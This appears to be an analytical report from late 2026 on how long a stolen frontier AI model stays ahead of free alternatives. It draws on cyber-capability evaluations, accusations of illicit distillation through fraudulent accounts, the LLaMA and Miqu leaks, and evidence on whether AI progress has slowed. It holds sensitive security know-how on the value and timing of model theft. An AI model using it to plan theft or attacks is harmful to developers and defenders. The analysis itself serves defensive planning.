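*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. The best American models gained full control, meaning the ability to run any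 code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. If an attacker can retry freely, one success in ten may be good enough, since ten independent attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. But the simulation understates the risk of retrying, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a company that monitors its network, a model that succeeds one time in ten is much less useful than one that succeeds seven times in ten.

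The lags in the table start on the day a closed model becomes public, so they understate the lead from stealing a model before its release. If somebody steals a model two months before release, and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the thief is ahead for eight months. A state with its own laboratories also has to adjust the estimate downward, because those laboratories have unreleased models too.

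AISI describes the cyber lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get equally good ones. A theft gives at least one attacker such a model early, so the lag roughly measures how much preparation time defenders lose.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A developer that is behind can gain some of a stronger model's capabilities through distillation, without stealing the weights. It sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely distill their own models, for instance to make a small, cheap version of a large one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

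On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of doing so on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. WaterISAC (2026), a security group for water utilities, names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberInsider, the agencies counted millions of requests and billions of tokens sent to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The agencies also claimed, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

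These accusations come from one side of a rivalry, and the amount of copying doesn't by itself prove the last one. Anthropic had already said in February that Chinese laboratories collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Lawfare reported. Assuming a generous 2,000 tokens per exchange, they would total about 130 gigabytes of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 21.6 terabytes, more than 150 times as much. So the copied answers can't have replaced pretraining, and the companies must have built capable models of their own before the answers were of much use. The answers could still have saved a lot of work in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use a tool, so "core" may be a fair description for that stage.

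For a company with a decent pretrained model, illicit distillation has some advantages over theft. It needs no break-in, and the company can repeat it with every new model the victim releases. But it transfers only what the company thinks to ask about and the stronger model does not refuse to answer. *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in an April 2026 memo that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. Distillation also requires access to the model, so a thief with an unreleased model is ahead of followers who cannot query it yet.

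Refusals may protect some dangerous skills in the same way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in attacking browsers. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards off, but the versions on sale have them on, so a developer distilling from those versions would have found fewer attacks to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't fit it well. It predicts a longer lag in cybersecurity than overall, whereas GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

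If the explanation is right, it weakens Banerjee's argument that a stolen model is worth little because free models are close behind. Free models would be furthest behind in the skills that companies refuse to sell, which are the skills that worried Nevo.

### If the followers' teacher slows down

Developers who train their models on the outputs of frontier models may slow down when the frontier does. How much this helps a thief depends on whether those developers can fully match the models they learn from or always stay somewhat behind.

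Suppose followers can fully match a model if they have enough time to learn from it. A later slowdown at the frontier wouldn't delay them in matching the stolen model, because that model is already on sale and they can learn from it now. They would run out of things to copy only after they had matched it, and the thief's lead would be over by then.

Now suppose that a follower always ends up 8 points below its teacher. To match a stolen frontier model that scores 160, it needs a teacher that scores 168. A frontier rising 14 points a year reaches that score in about 7 months, and one rising 7 points a year takes about 14. Halving the pace of the frontier therefore doubles the thief's lead, even though nobody has acted to slow the followers.

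The evidence leans towards something in between. Followers have stayed behind for years, and Kratsios's remark about incomplete copies supports the second case. But the Chinese companies also do their own research. Moonshot designed an unusual architecture for Kimi K3, which it could not have obtained by querying Claude. If progress at the frontier slowed, such followers would probably slow too, but by less. The American action against distillation could eventually show how much they depend on it, though its effect will be hard to separate from that of the chip controls tightened at the same time.

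A slowdown that consists of later releases has a different effect. If a developer keeps a finished model to itself for an extra six months, followers start learning from it six months later, and someone who stole it at the start gains at least that much time.

### LLaMA and Miqu

The two best-known leaks show how quickly free models have overtaken a leaked one, although neither leaked model was the best of its day.

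Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and on 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. By Meta's account, the 13-billion-weight version outperformed OpenAI's 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and the largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind. Models already available to download, such as BLOOM, were no better than GPT-3. LLaMA was therefore well ahead of other downloadable models, but it was near the frontier only briefly, because OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

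The first serious challenger was Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released on 25 May 2023. It ranked above LLaMA on a popular leaderboard for a few weeks, until people found that the leaderboard's version of one test had underrated LLaMA. The leaked model's lead clearly ended on 18 July, when Meta published Llama 2, which was better and free for most commercial uses. Someone who had taken LLaMA in March was ahead of the public for about four and a half months, and lost that lead mainly because Meta released a successor.

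Miqu's lead was even shorter. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, said that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. Users found it close to Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only as a service, and better than Mixtral 8x7B, the best model Mistral had given away. About a week after the leak, Alibaba published Qwen1.5-72B, which people rated about equal to Mistral Medium when they compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. If that comparison is wrong, the lead still ended by 18 April, when Meta published Llama 3, whose larger version was clearly better. Miqu's lead therefore lasted between one and twelve weeks.

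A stolen copy of GPT-4 would have stayed ahead far longer. Mixtral 8x22B was one of the best open-weight models when Mistral published it in April 2024, thirteen months after GPT-4's release, but it was still almost five points below GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model passed GPT-4 that July, so a thief would have had a lead of about sixteen months. Yet Epoch's average lag for the period that includes those months is three months. That average covers every day and every leading model, so it is a poor guide to the lead from stealing a rare model that is far ahead of the rest, which is the kind a thief would most want.

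## Checking whether AI progress has slowed

GPT-4 would have given a thief such a long lead partly because the frontier hardly moved for a year after its release. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose only from 125.8 in March 2023 to 127.3 in April 2024, then rose by 15 points over the next eight months. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the faster trend began around the time people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. They were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, but overall progress in capabilities was speeding up, and as of December 2026 it has not slowed again.

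### The debate about pretraining

Until 2023, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining with more text, weights and chips. The philosopher Toby Ord cites an estimate that the compute used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. In November 2024, several news organisations, relying mostly on unnamed employees, reported disappointing results from the next increase in scale. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that, according to these employees, models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, perhaps too small to justify releasing them.

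Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS conference that December that pretraining "as we know it" would end. He reasoned that computers keep getting faster but there is only one internet to supply training data, which he compared to fossil fuel. He named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible ways forward, and did not predict that AI progress would end.

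The heads of the laboratories answered that progress was continuing. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on social media that there was no wall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote, in a longer reply that Ord quotes, that what developers scale up changes from time to time. It was pretraining from 2020 to 2023, he wrote, and in 2024 reinforcement learning, which trains a model to reason in writing before it answers, became a new focus. Amodei and Sutskever disagreed less than the headlines suggested, since both expected progress to come from a new source.

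Two OpenAI releases in 2025 prolonged the debate over whether AI progress had slowed. GPT-4.5, released in February, was the largest model OpenAI had released and was very expensive to use. It scored 137 on Epoch's index, five points below o1, a model ten weeks older. GPT-5, released in August, disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some users missed the previous model so much that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

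GPT-5 scored 150, about one point more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and 24 points more than GPT-4. When a developer releases models every few months, each one improves only a little on the last, even if the developer is making fast progress.

### What a scaling law promises

A model's pretraining *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the one that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all *N* tokens:

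*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 40 percent has a loss of 0.92. At 50 percent, the loss is 0.69.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the compute *C* spent on training. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text can't be predicted perfectly. *A* and α are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the avoidable part of the loss by the same percentage, which is about 11 percent if α is 0.05.

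Suppose a training run that costs $10 million leaves an avoidable loss of 1.00, one that costs $100 million leaves 0.89, and one that costs $1 billion leaves 0.79. The first increase in spending, $90 million, reduces the loss by 0.11. The second, $900 million, reduces it by 0.10, so each extra dollar achieves about an eleventh as much. The scaling law has held exactly, but an executive could reasonably call the $1 billion run a disappointment given its cost. Ord draws the same distinction when he writes that the scaling laws might still be operating although developers could no longer benefit from them through rapid scaling.

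The law also predicts only the loss, not how much a given fall in loss will help a model repair a program or plan an attack.

### The shortage of good text

A developer who multiplies compute also needs more training text, or the gains will fall short of what the formula predicts. According to Ord, the indexed web holds about 30 times as many tokens as developers used to pretrain a model at GPT-4's level. But good text is scarce, and court documents show that Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, a pirate library of books, because it couldn't reach GPT-4's level without it.

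Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much improvements in training text have contributed to pretraining progress. They trained small models using combinations of published model-building recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

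Patel and Han warn that the main driver of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic text can't make up for a shortage of new human text, though they say they have no active reason to expect this. Their factor of 12 is probably too high for frontier models. Their experiments used at most 10^19 operations, while a frontier run may use millions of times as many, and they note that small models gain more from carefully chosen text than large ones do.

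Developers can make some of the missing text. In one method that Ord describes, a reasoning model writes large numbers of proofs and programs, a computer checks them, and the developer adds the best ones to the training data for the next model. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, so it helps more with mathematics than with history.

### Where the progress came from

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. OpenAI's own chart, which Ord reproduces, showed that o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning and with more inference compute per question. Developers now had two more ways to improve models by using more compute.

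For two years, outsiders could only guess how much pretraining still contributed. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of the company's pretrained models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led a well-known early paper on scaling laws, replied with Anthropic's figures. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists some of these figures. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, so they differ slightly from Epoch's own.

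| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but o1 and o3 both score higher. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

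The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-5.2 scores 26 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Models therefore kept improving for nearly three years while pretraining, an input that had driven progress for years, barely changed.

The November 2024 reports were therefore broadly right about OpenAI's pretraining. But GPT-4.5 shows that a larger pretraining run could still lower the loss. Such a run was a poor use of money once reasoning offered larger gains. Raschka argues that pretraining never plateaued and merely became boring, which fits GPT-4.5 better than it fits the flat periods before and after it.

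Pretraining has since picked up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the faster fall is partly catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of data. None of these readings supports the idea that pretraining ended permanently in 2024.

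*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than bigger training runs, has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A US executive order had used 10^26 operations as its threshold for the models that most needed oversight.

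Outsiders can't check Kaplan's statement against Anthropic's full records, but OpenAI's long flat stretch is consistent with it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to try out new methods, and many methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, some algorithmic progress would stop too.

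### How fast the index has risen

Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Its more recent estimate is that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies an earlier pace of seven or eight points a year.

In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above what Epoch AI had expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and the best score a year before Fable's was Gemini 3 Pro's 154, so the top score rose by about 20 points in twelve months. This increase is uncertain because Epoch revises its scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166, for example. But even if the increase were three points smaller, it would still exceed the 14-point trend.

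Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speed-up was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checked which best predicted the later part of each. The series were the index, a mathematics index, a test of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, and the time horizons published by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines described the progress best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models.

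The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can grade the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. If so, a stolen model would fall behind more slowly on that work than the index suggests.

Developers also sped up at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Each company may have doubled its pace once, when it began large-scale training in reasoning. If so, the fast pace could continue without getting any faster, and the past year's 20 points would be a poor basis for projecting an ever-steeper curve.

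### Progress at a fixed price

Some of the progress came from spending more on each answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on the market. They then estimated how fast scores rose over time, first ignoring cost and then holding it constant.

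The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers measured progress in log odds, ln(*Y* / (1 − *Y*)), where *Y* is the share of correct answers. In their main sample, which leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, the results were:

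| Benchmark | Yearly gain in log odds | Yearly gain with cost held constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 |

A gain of 1.30 would take a model from 50 percent to 79 percent in a year, while a gain of 0.68 would take it only to 66 percent. At a constant cost, progress was therefore about half as fast on the science questions, a fifth slower on software and a sixth slower on mathematics. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have helped more on the software and mathematics benchmarks, without directly making answers more expensive.

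The GPQA-Diamond result is weaker than it looks. Holding cost constant made no difference among the seven models that set new records on the benchmark, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of cost and time. The SWE-bench Verified evidence comes from 13 data points and is compatible with no progress, and none of the evidence covers 2026.

Someone with a fixed budget should still expect better models to arrive more slowly than the record scores suggest, at least for hard science questions. The delay may be short, because Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an answer that costs $10 when a model sets a record may cost $1 to $2 a year later. Ord expected inference to become more expensive instead, and argued that this would make stolen weights less valuable.

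### Telling a slower input from slower progress

The usual mistake is to infer a slowdown in capability from a slowdown in one input. Developers can often make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold in a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. If compute only doubles the following year but methods improve by a factor of 7.5, the increase is again fifteenfold. Someone who tracked only chip purchases would wrongly report a sharp slowdown in AI progress.

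A reader who hears that AI is slowing down can check in this order:

1. **Find out what has slowed.** Pretraining loss, chips, spending and the size of the largest model say something about inputs. They are reasons to look for a slowdown in capability, but they can't establish one.
2. **Compare the best score on a broad index with the best score at least a year earlier.** If the pace halved from 14 points a year to seven, the frontier would be only 3.5 points short after six months. That is too little to rely on, since Epoch's 90 percent range for a single model such as GPT-5.2 is eight points wide. After a year it would be seven points short.
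3. **Repeat the comparison for the holder's task and budget.** Progress can slow in science questions at a fixed price while the record for programming keeps rising.
4. **Ask what developers have built but not released.** If they hold back finished models, deliberately or because they lack the chips to serve them, the public record will slow down even if the true frontier doesn't.

In November 2024, this check would have correctly shown that AI progress had not slowed, even though pretraining had. One of the best models on sale, o1-preview, scored 135, about nine points more than GPT-4, which was still the best model a year earlier. That was slightly faster than the old trend of seven or eight points a year.

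Wrongly concluding that AI progress had slowed would have misled a security team. Suppose someone had stolen o1-preview on its release day, and the team had assumed from the news that it would stay near the frontier as long as GPT-4 had. GPT-4 stayed within five points of the best released model for fourteen to eighteen months, depending on the version of Epoch's scores. But OpenAI released o1, which scored seven points higher than o1-preview, after 96 days. The team would have overestimated o1-preview's time near the frontier by at least eleven months.

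Faster improvement in a model's loss doesn't prove that its capabilities are improving faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR tries to explain why the loss of OpenAI's models breaks from its old trend while two capability indices do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can get much better at predicting the next token without improving as much at long reasoning.

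### Signs of faster and slower progress in late 2026

| Sign | What it measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, above the earlier trend | Capability | Faster |
| Anthropic has a much stronger unreleased model | Capability | Faster |
| Anthropic develops its AI about twice as fast as a year ago | Pace of development | Faster |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls seven times as fast as before | Input | Faster |
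| The AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts | Expert judgement | Faster |
| New chip capacity grows more slowly than in 2023 | Input | Slower |
| Running record-setting models costs more each year | Cost | Slower |

The direct evidence about capability suggests that progress has sped up. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2. The frontier is therefore ahead of the best public models, and a thief who steals Claude Fable 5.2 today gets a model that Anthropic has already surpassed.

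METR estimates that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier (AP, 2026). This estimate deserves some caution because, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret that evidence.

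The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier on 10 November 2026. All the forecasters who wrote the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding.

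Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This is still far from a shortage. At that rate, suppliers that sold 100 units of computing power in one quarter would sell 250 in the same quarter a year later, on top of everything already installed. The index still gained about 20 points in the past year, so the slower growth in chips has not yet noticeably held capability back.

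A high score can still exaggerate what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but Astra's average grade was 17 points lower. These results show that models have a lot of room to improve, but Hong tested them at only one point in time, so the results don't show whether progress has slowed.

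### What could slow progress by accident

Developers may one day slow down on purpose, but several things could slow them against their will. They could run out of good text, as Patel and Han fear, if synthetic data turn out to be a poor substitute. Limits on manufacturing or electricity could also slow the growth in chips further, leaving researchers with too few to test new methods at scale.

Developers could also run short of money. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold a year. If customers won't pay that much, developers will have less reason to train the next model. The researchers add that reinforcement learning needs many answers from the model, so expensive answers make each round of training slower and more costly.

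The computing power used for reinforcement learning could stop growing so fast. It was easy to multiply at first because developers used little of it compared with pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's chips, it can't grow much faster than the total supply. Developers could also run out of useful tasks that a computer can grade. In that case, progress in programming and mathematics might slow first, because they have gained the most from this kind of training.

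A shortage of chips and a shortage of new text could affect a thief's lead differently. A chip shortage would probably affect trailing developers first because they have fewer chips, so open-weight models would take longer to match a stolen model. A text shortage would slow the leading developers first, while trailing developers could still improve by using existing text better. The stolen model would then stay near the frontier for longer, but open-weight models could catch up with it as quickly as before.

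## Calculating how much longer a model lasts when progress slows

How a slowdown affects a stolen model's value depends on which developers slow down. The leading developers build better models than the stolen one, while the developers behind them release free models that catch up to it. Two simple division calculations can show these effects separately. They are an illustration, not a published method, and assume that the holder never improves the stolen copy.

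### Two divisions

Suppose the stolen model is the best in existence on the day of the theft and scores *m* on a capability index. The frontier gains *g* points a year, so after *t* years the best score is *m* + *gt*. The stolen model stays near the frontier until *gt* reaches *D*, the largest distance in points that the holder can tolerate:

time near the frontier = *D* / *g*

The best model the holder could have had without the theft starts *G* points below the stolen one and gains *f* points a year. After *t* years it scores *m* − *G* + *ft*, which reaches *m* when *ft* = *G*:

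time ahead of alternatives = *G* / *f*

The frontier's pace, *g*, does not appear in *G* / *f* because the distance free models have to cover is fixed at the time of the theft. The frontier's pace matters only if it affected the gap before the theft or changes the followers' pace afterwards.

Suppose *g* and *f* are both 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen at that rate since September 2024, and open-weight models have risen about as fast. The best open-weight score rose from 129.0 for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024 to 157.3 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

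Suppose the holder tolerates a gap of seven points on Epoch's index. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fit a formula that links a model's capability to its time horizon. By that formula, a model seven points ahead can handle tasks roughly three times as long, though they call this way of reading the scores "fairly speculative".

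Finally, assume the followers lag by nine months. This is the eight months CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, plus one month because the thief takes the model a month before its release. At 14 points a year, a nine-month lag is a gap of 10.5 points. The stolen model then stays near the frontier for 7 / 14 of a year, or six months, and ahead of alternatives for 10.5 / 14 of a year, or nine months.

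Suppose that on the day of the theft, progress slows to half its pace. Half is a reasonable guess for a slowdown in which developers stop increasing the compute they use for training. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would then still raise capability by about 0.3 of their units a year (about seven points on Epoch's scale), compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. The estimate is very uncertain, since their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units would keep the stolen model near the frontier for anywhere from seven months to three years.

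| Who slows to half pace on the day of the theft | *g* | *f* | Months near the frontier | Months ahead of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14 | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Everyone | 7 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the frontier | 7 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Only the followers | 14 | 7 | 6 | 18 |

The claim that slower progress keeps a stolen model valuable for longer is fully true only when everyone slows down. If only the frontier slows, a thief who wants a model close to the best gets six more months of value from it, but one who wants a model better than those free to download gets no extra time.

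If only the followers slow, the thief stays ahead of free models for a year and a half, but by then the frontier is 21 points above the stolen model. Ahmed's warning about Chinese developers describes a milder version of this case, because chip controls and the crackdown on distillation would slow them but not the American leaders. A criminal group with a stolen American model would then keep its advantage longer, but a government trying to match the United States would still need a newer model after six months.

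The case in which only the frontier slows can last only until the followers catch up. Followers who gain 14 points a year on a frontier gaining seven will close a 10.5-point gap in 18 months and become the frontier themselves. This doesn't change the table, but it would matter to a holder who tolerates a distance of 14 points. *D* / *g* gives that holder 24 months, but if the former followers kept up their pace after taking the lead, the best score would be 14 points higher after 21 months.

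### Stolen on the first day or later

The calculations so far assume that the slowdown starts on the day of the theft. Suppose instead that it has gone on for years, that the frontier and the followers both gain seven points a year, and that the followers are still nine months behind. Nine months of progress at that rate is 5.25 points, so the stolen model starts 5.25 points ahead of the alternatives. The followers close that gap in 5.25 / 7 of a year, or nine months, the same time as if progress had never slowed.

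The thief's lead is also smaller while it lasts. A lead that starts at *G* points and shrinks steadily to zero forms a triangle on a graph of points against time, so its total size is half the gap times the duration:

total advantage = ½ × *G* × (*G* / *f*)

Without a slowdown, the thief's total advantage over free models is ½ × 10.5 × 0.75, or about 3.9 point-years. Late in the long slowdown, it is ½ × 5.25 × 0.75, or about 2.0. Slow progress has halved the advantage, so the claim reverses by this measure. If everyone slows on the day of the theft, the total advantage instead doubles to 7.9 point-years.

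Time near the frontier is 12 months whether the theft comes early or late, because it depends only on *D* and on the frontier's pace after the theft.

If the followers slow on the same day as the frontier and by the same amount, the gap stays at 10.5 points and their lag grows to 18 months. The gap shrinks to 5.25 points and the lag stays at nine months only if the followers keep their old pace for another nine months, until they reach the score at which the frontier slowed. The table shows what each case means for a thief.

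| When the followers slow | Lead if stolen on the first day | Lead if stolen nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| The same day as the frontier | 18 months, starting at 10.5 points | 18 months, starting at 10.5 points |
| Nine months after the frontier | 9 months, starting at 10.5 points | 9 months, starting at 5.25 points |
| Never | 9 months, starting at 10.5 points | 4.5 months, starting at 5.25 points |

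Followers might also slow on the same day as the frontier, then close half the gap over the following years. A thief who stole a model that day would be ahead of them for about 18 months. The lead would be only nine months if the theft happened years later, once followers were again progressing at the same pace as the frontier.

How long a stolen model stays ahead can depend heavily on when it is stolen, as the year after GPT-4's release shows. In March 2023, GPT-4 came out 16.5 points above LLaMA, the best model anyone could download. By 9 April 2024, when OpenAI released an improved GPT-4 Turbo, the frontier had barely moved, and the gap to the best open-weight model in Epoch's data had shrunk to 9.6 points. Llama 3.1 passed both OpenAI models on the same day in July 2024, so a thief who took each model at its release would have stayed ahead for sixteen months with GPT-4 but only three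 and a half with GPT-4 Turbo.

This is one episode, and LLaMA's score is uncertain by several points. Progress at the frontier had also almost stopped rather than halved. But the comparison is a good reason to measure the gap again before estimating how long a model stolen late in a slowdown will stay valuable. A security team that divided the old gap of 10.5 points by the new pace of seven points a year would expect 18 months of advantage, when the true figure might be nine months.

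### What slower replacement is worth

Economists have a related calculation for products that newer ones replace. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of growth through creative destruction, the firm with the best product earns a steady profit until a rival's invention takes its place. Nobody knows when that will happen, but it happens at an average rate of *δ* (delta) times a year, so the chance that the firm is still earning after *t* years is *e*^(−*δt*). At an interest rate *r*, a dollar earned then is worth *e*^(−*rt*) dollars today. Adding up all future profits gives

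value = *π* / (*r* + *δ*)

where *π* is the yearly profit. The sum is the same if the product loses its profit gradually at the rate *δ*, as AI models do, instead of all at once.

Zhang and colleagues put the decay rate *δ* for a frontier model version at 3.2 a year. With interest at 10 percent, the version is worth *π* / 3.3, or a little under four months of its initial profit. If rivals improve half as fast, *δ* falls to 1.6 and the value rises 1.9-fold to *π* / 1.7, or about seven months of initial profit. The half-life, ln 2 / *δ*, rises from about 11 weeks to about 23.

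Halving the replacement rate doesn't quite double the model's value, because the interest rate stays the same. The shortfall is small here because replacement accounts for nearly all of the 3.3, and the value still rises by a factor of about 1.9 anywhere in the researchers' range of 2.4 to 3.6. The shortfall would be much larger for a product that rivals replace slowly. If the replacement rate were 0.2 a year, halving it would raise the value by only half.

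The calculation applies to a thief who sells access to the model, and assumes a market of constant size. If profits across the market grow at a rate *n*, the model's value becomes *π* / (*r* + *δ* − *n*), and a slowdown raises it by a larger factor. OpenAI's total revenue has been roughly tripling each year, a growth rate of about 1.1 log points. With *n* at 1.1, halving the replacement rate raises the value from *π* / 2.2 to *π* / 0.6, a factor of 3.7. But revenue has grown so fast partly because the models keep getting better. If market growth halved too, the value would again rise by a factor of 1.9.

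The benefit would also be delayed, because customers need time to test a new model and adapt their software to it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of a switch takes five and a half weeks. A thief who began selling on the first day of a slowdown would therefore keep losing customers for a month or two to models released before the slowdown.

### How steady has growth been?

*D* / *g* assumes that progress is linear, which has fit the past two years well. Nine models led Epoch's index at some point between September 2024 and December 2025, and all nine have since fallen seven points behind. This took them between five and eight months, with a median of six and a half, close to the six months (7 / 14 of a year) that the formula predicts. Epoch calculated the rate of 14 points a year partly from these same models, so the match shows that progress was steady, but not that the formula can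 predict how long future models will last.

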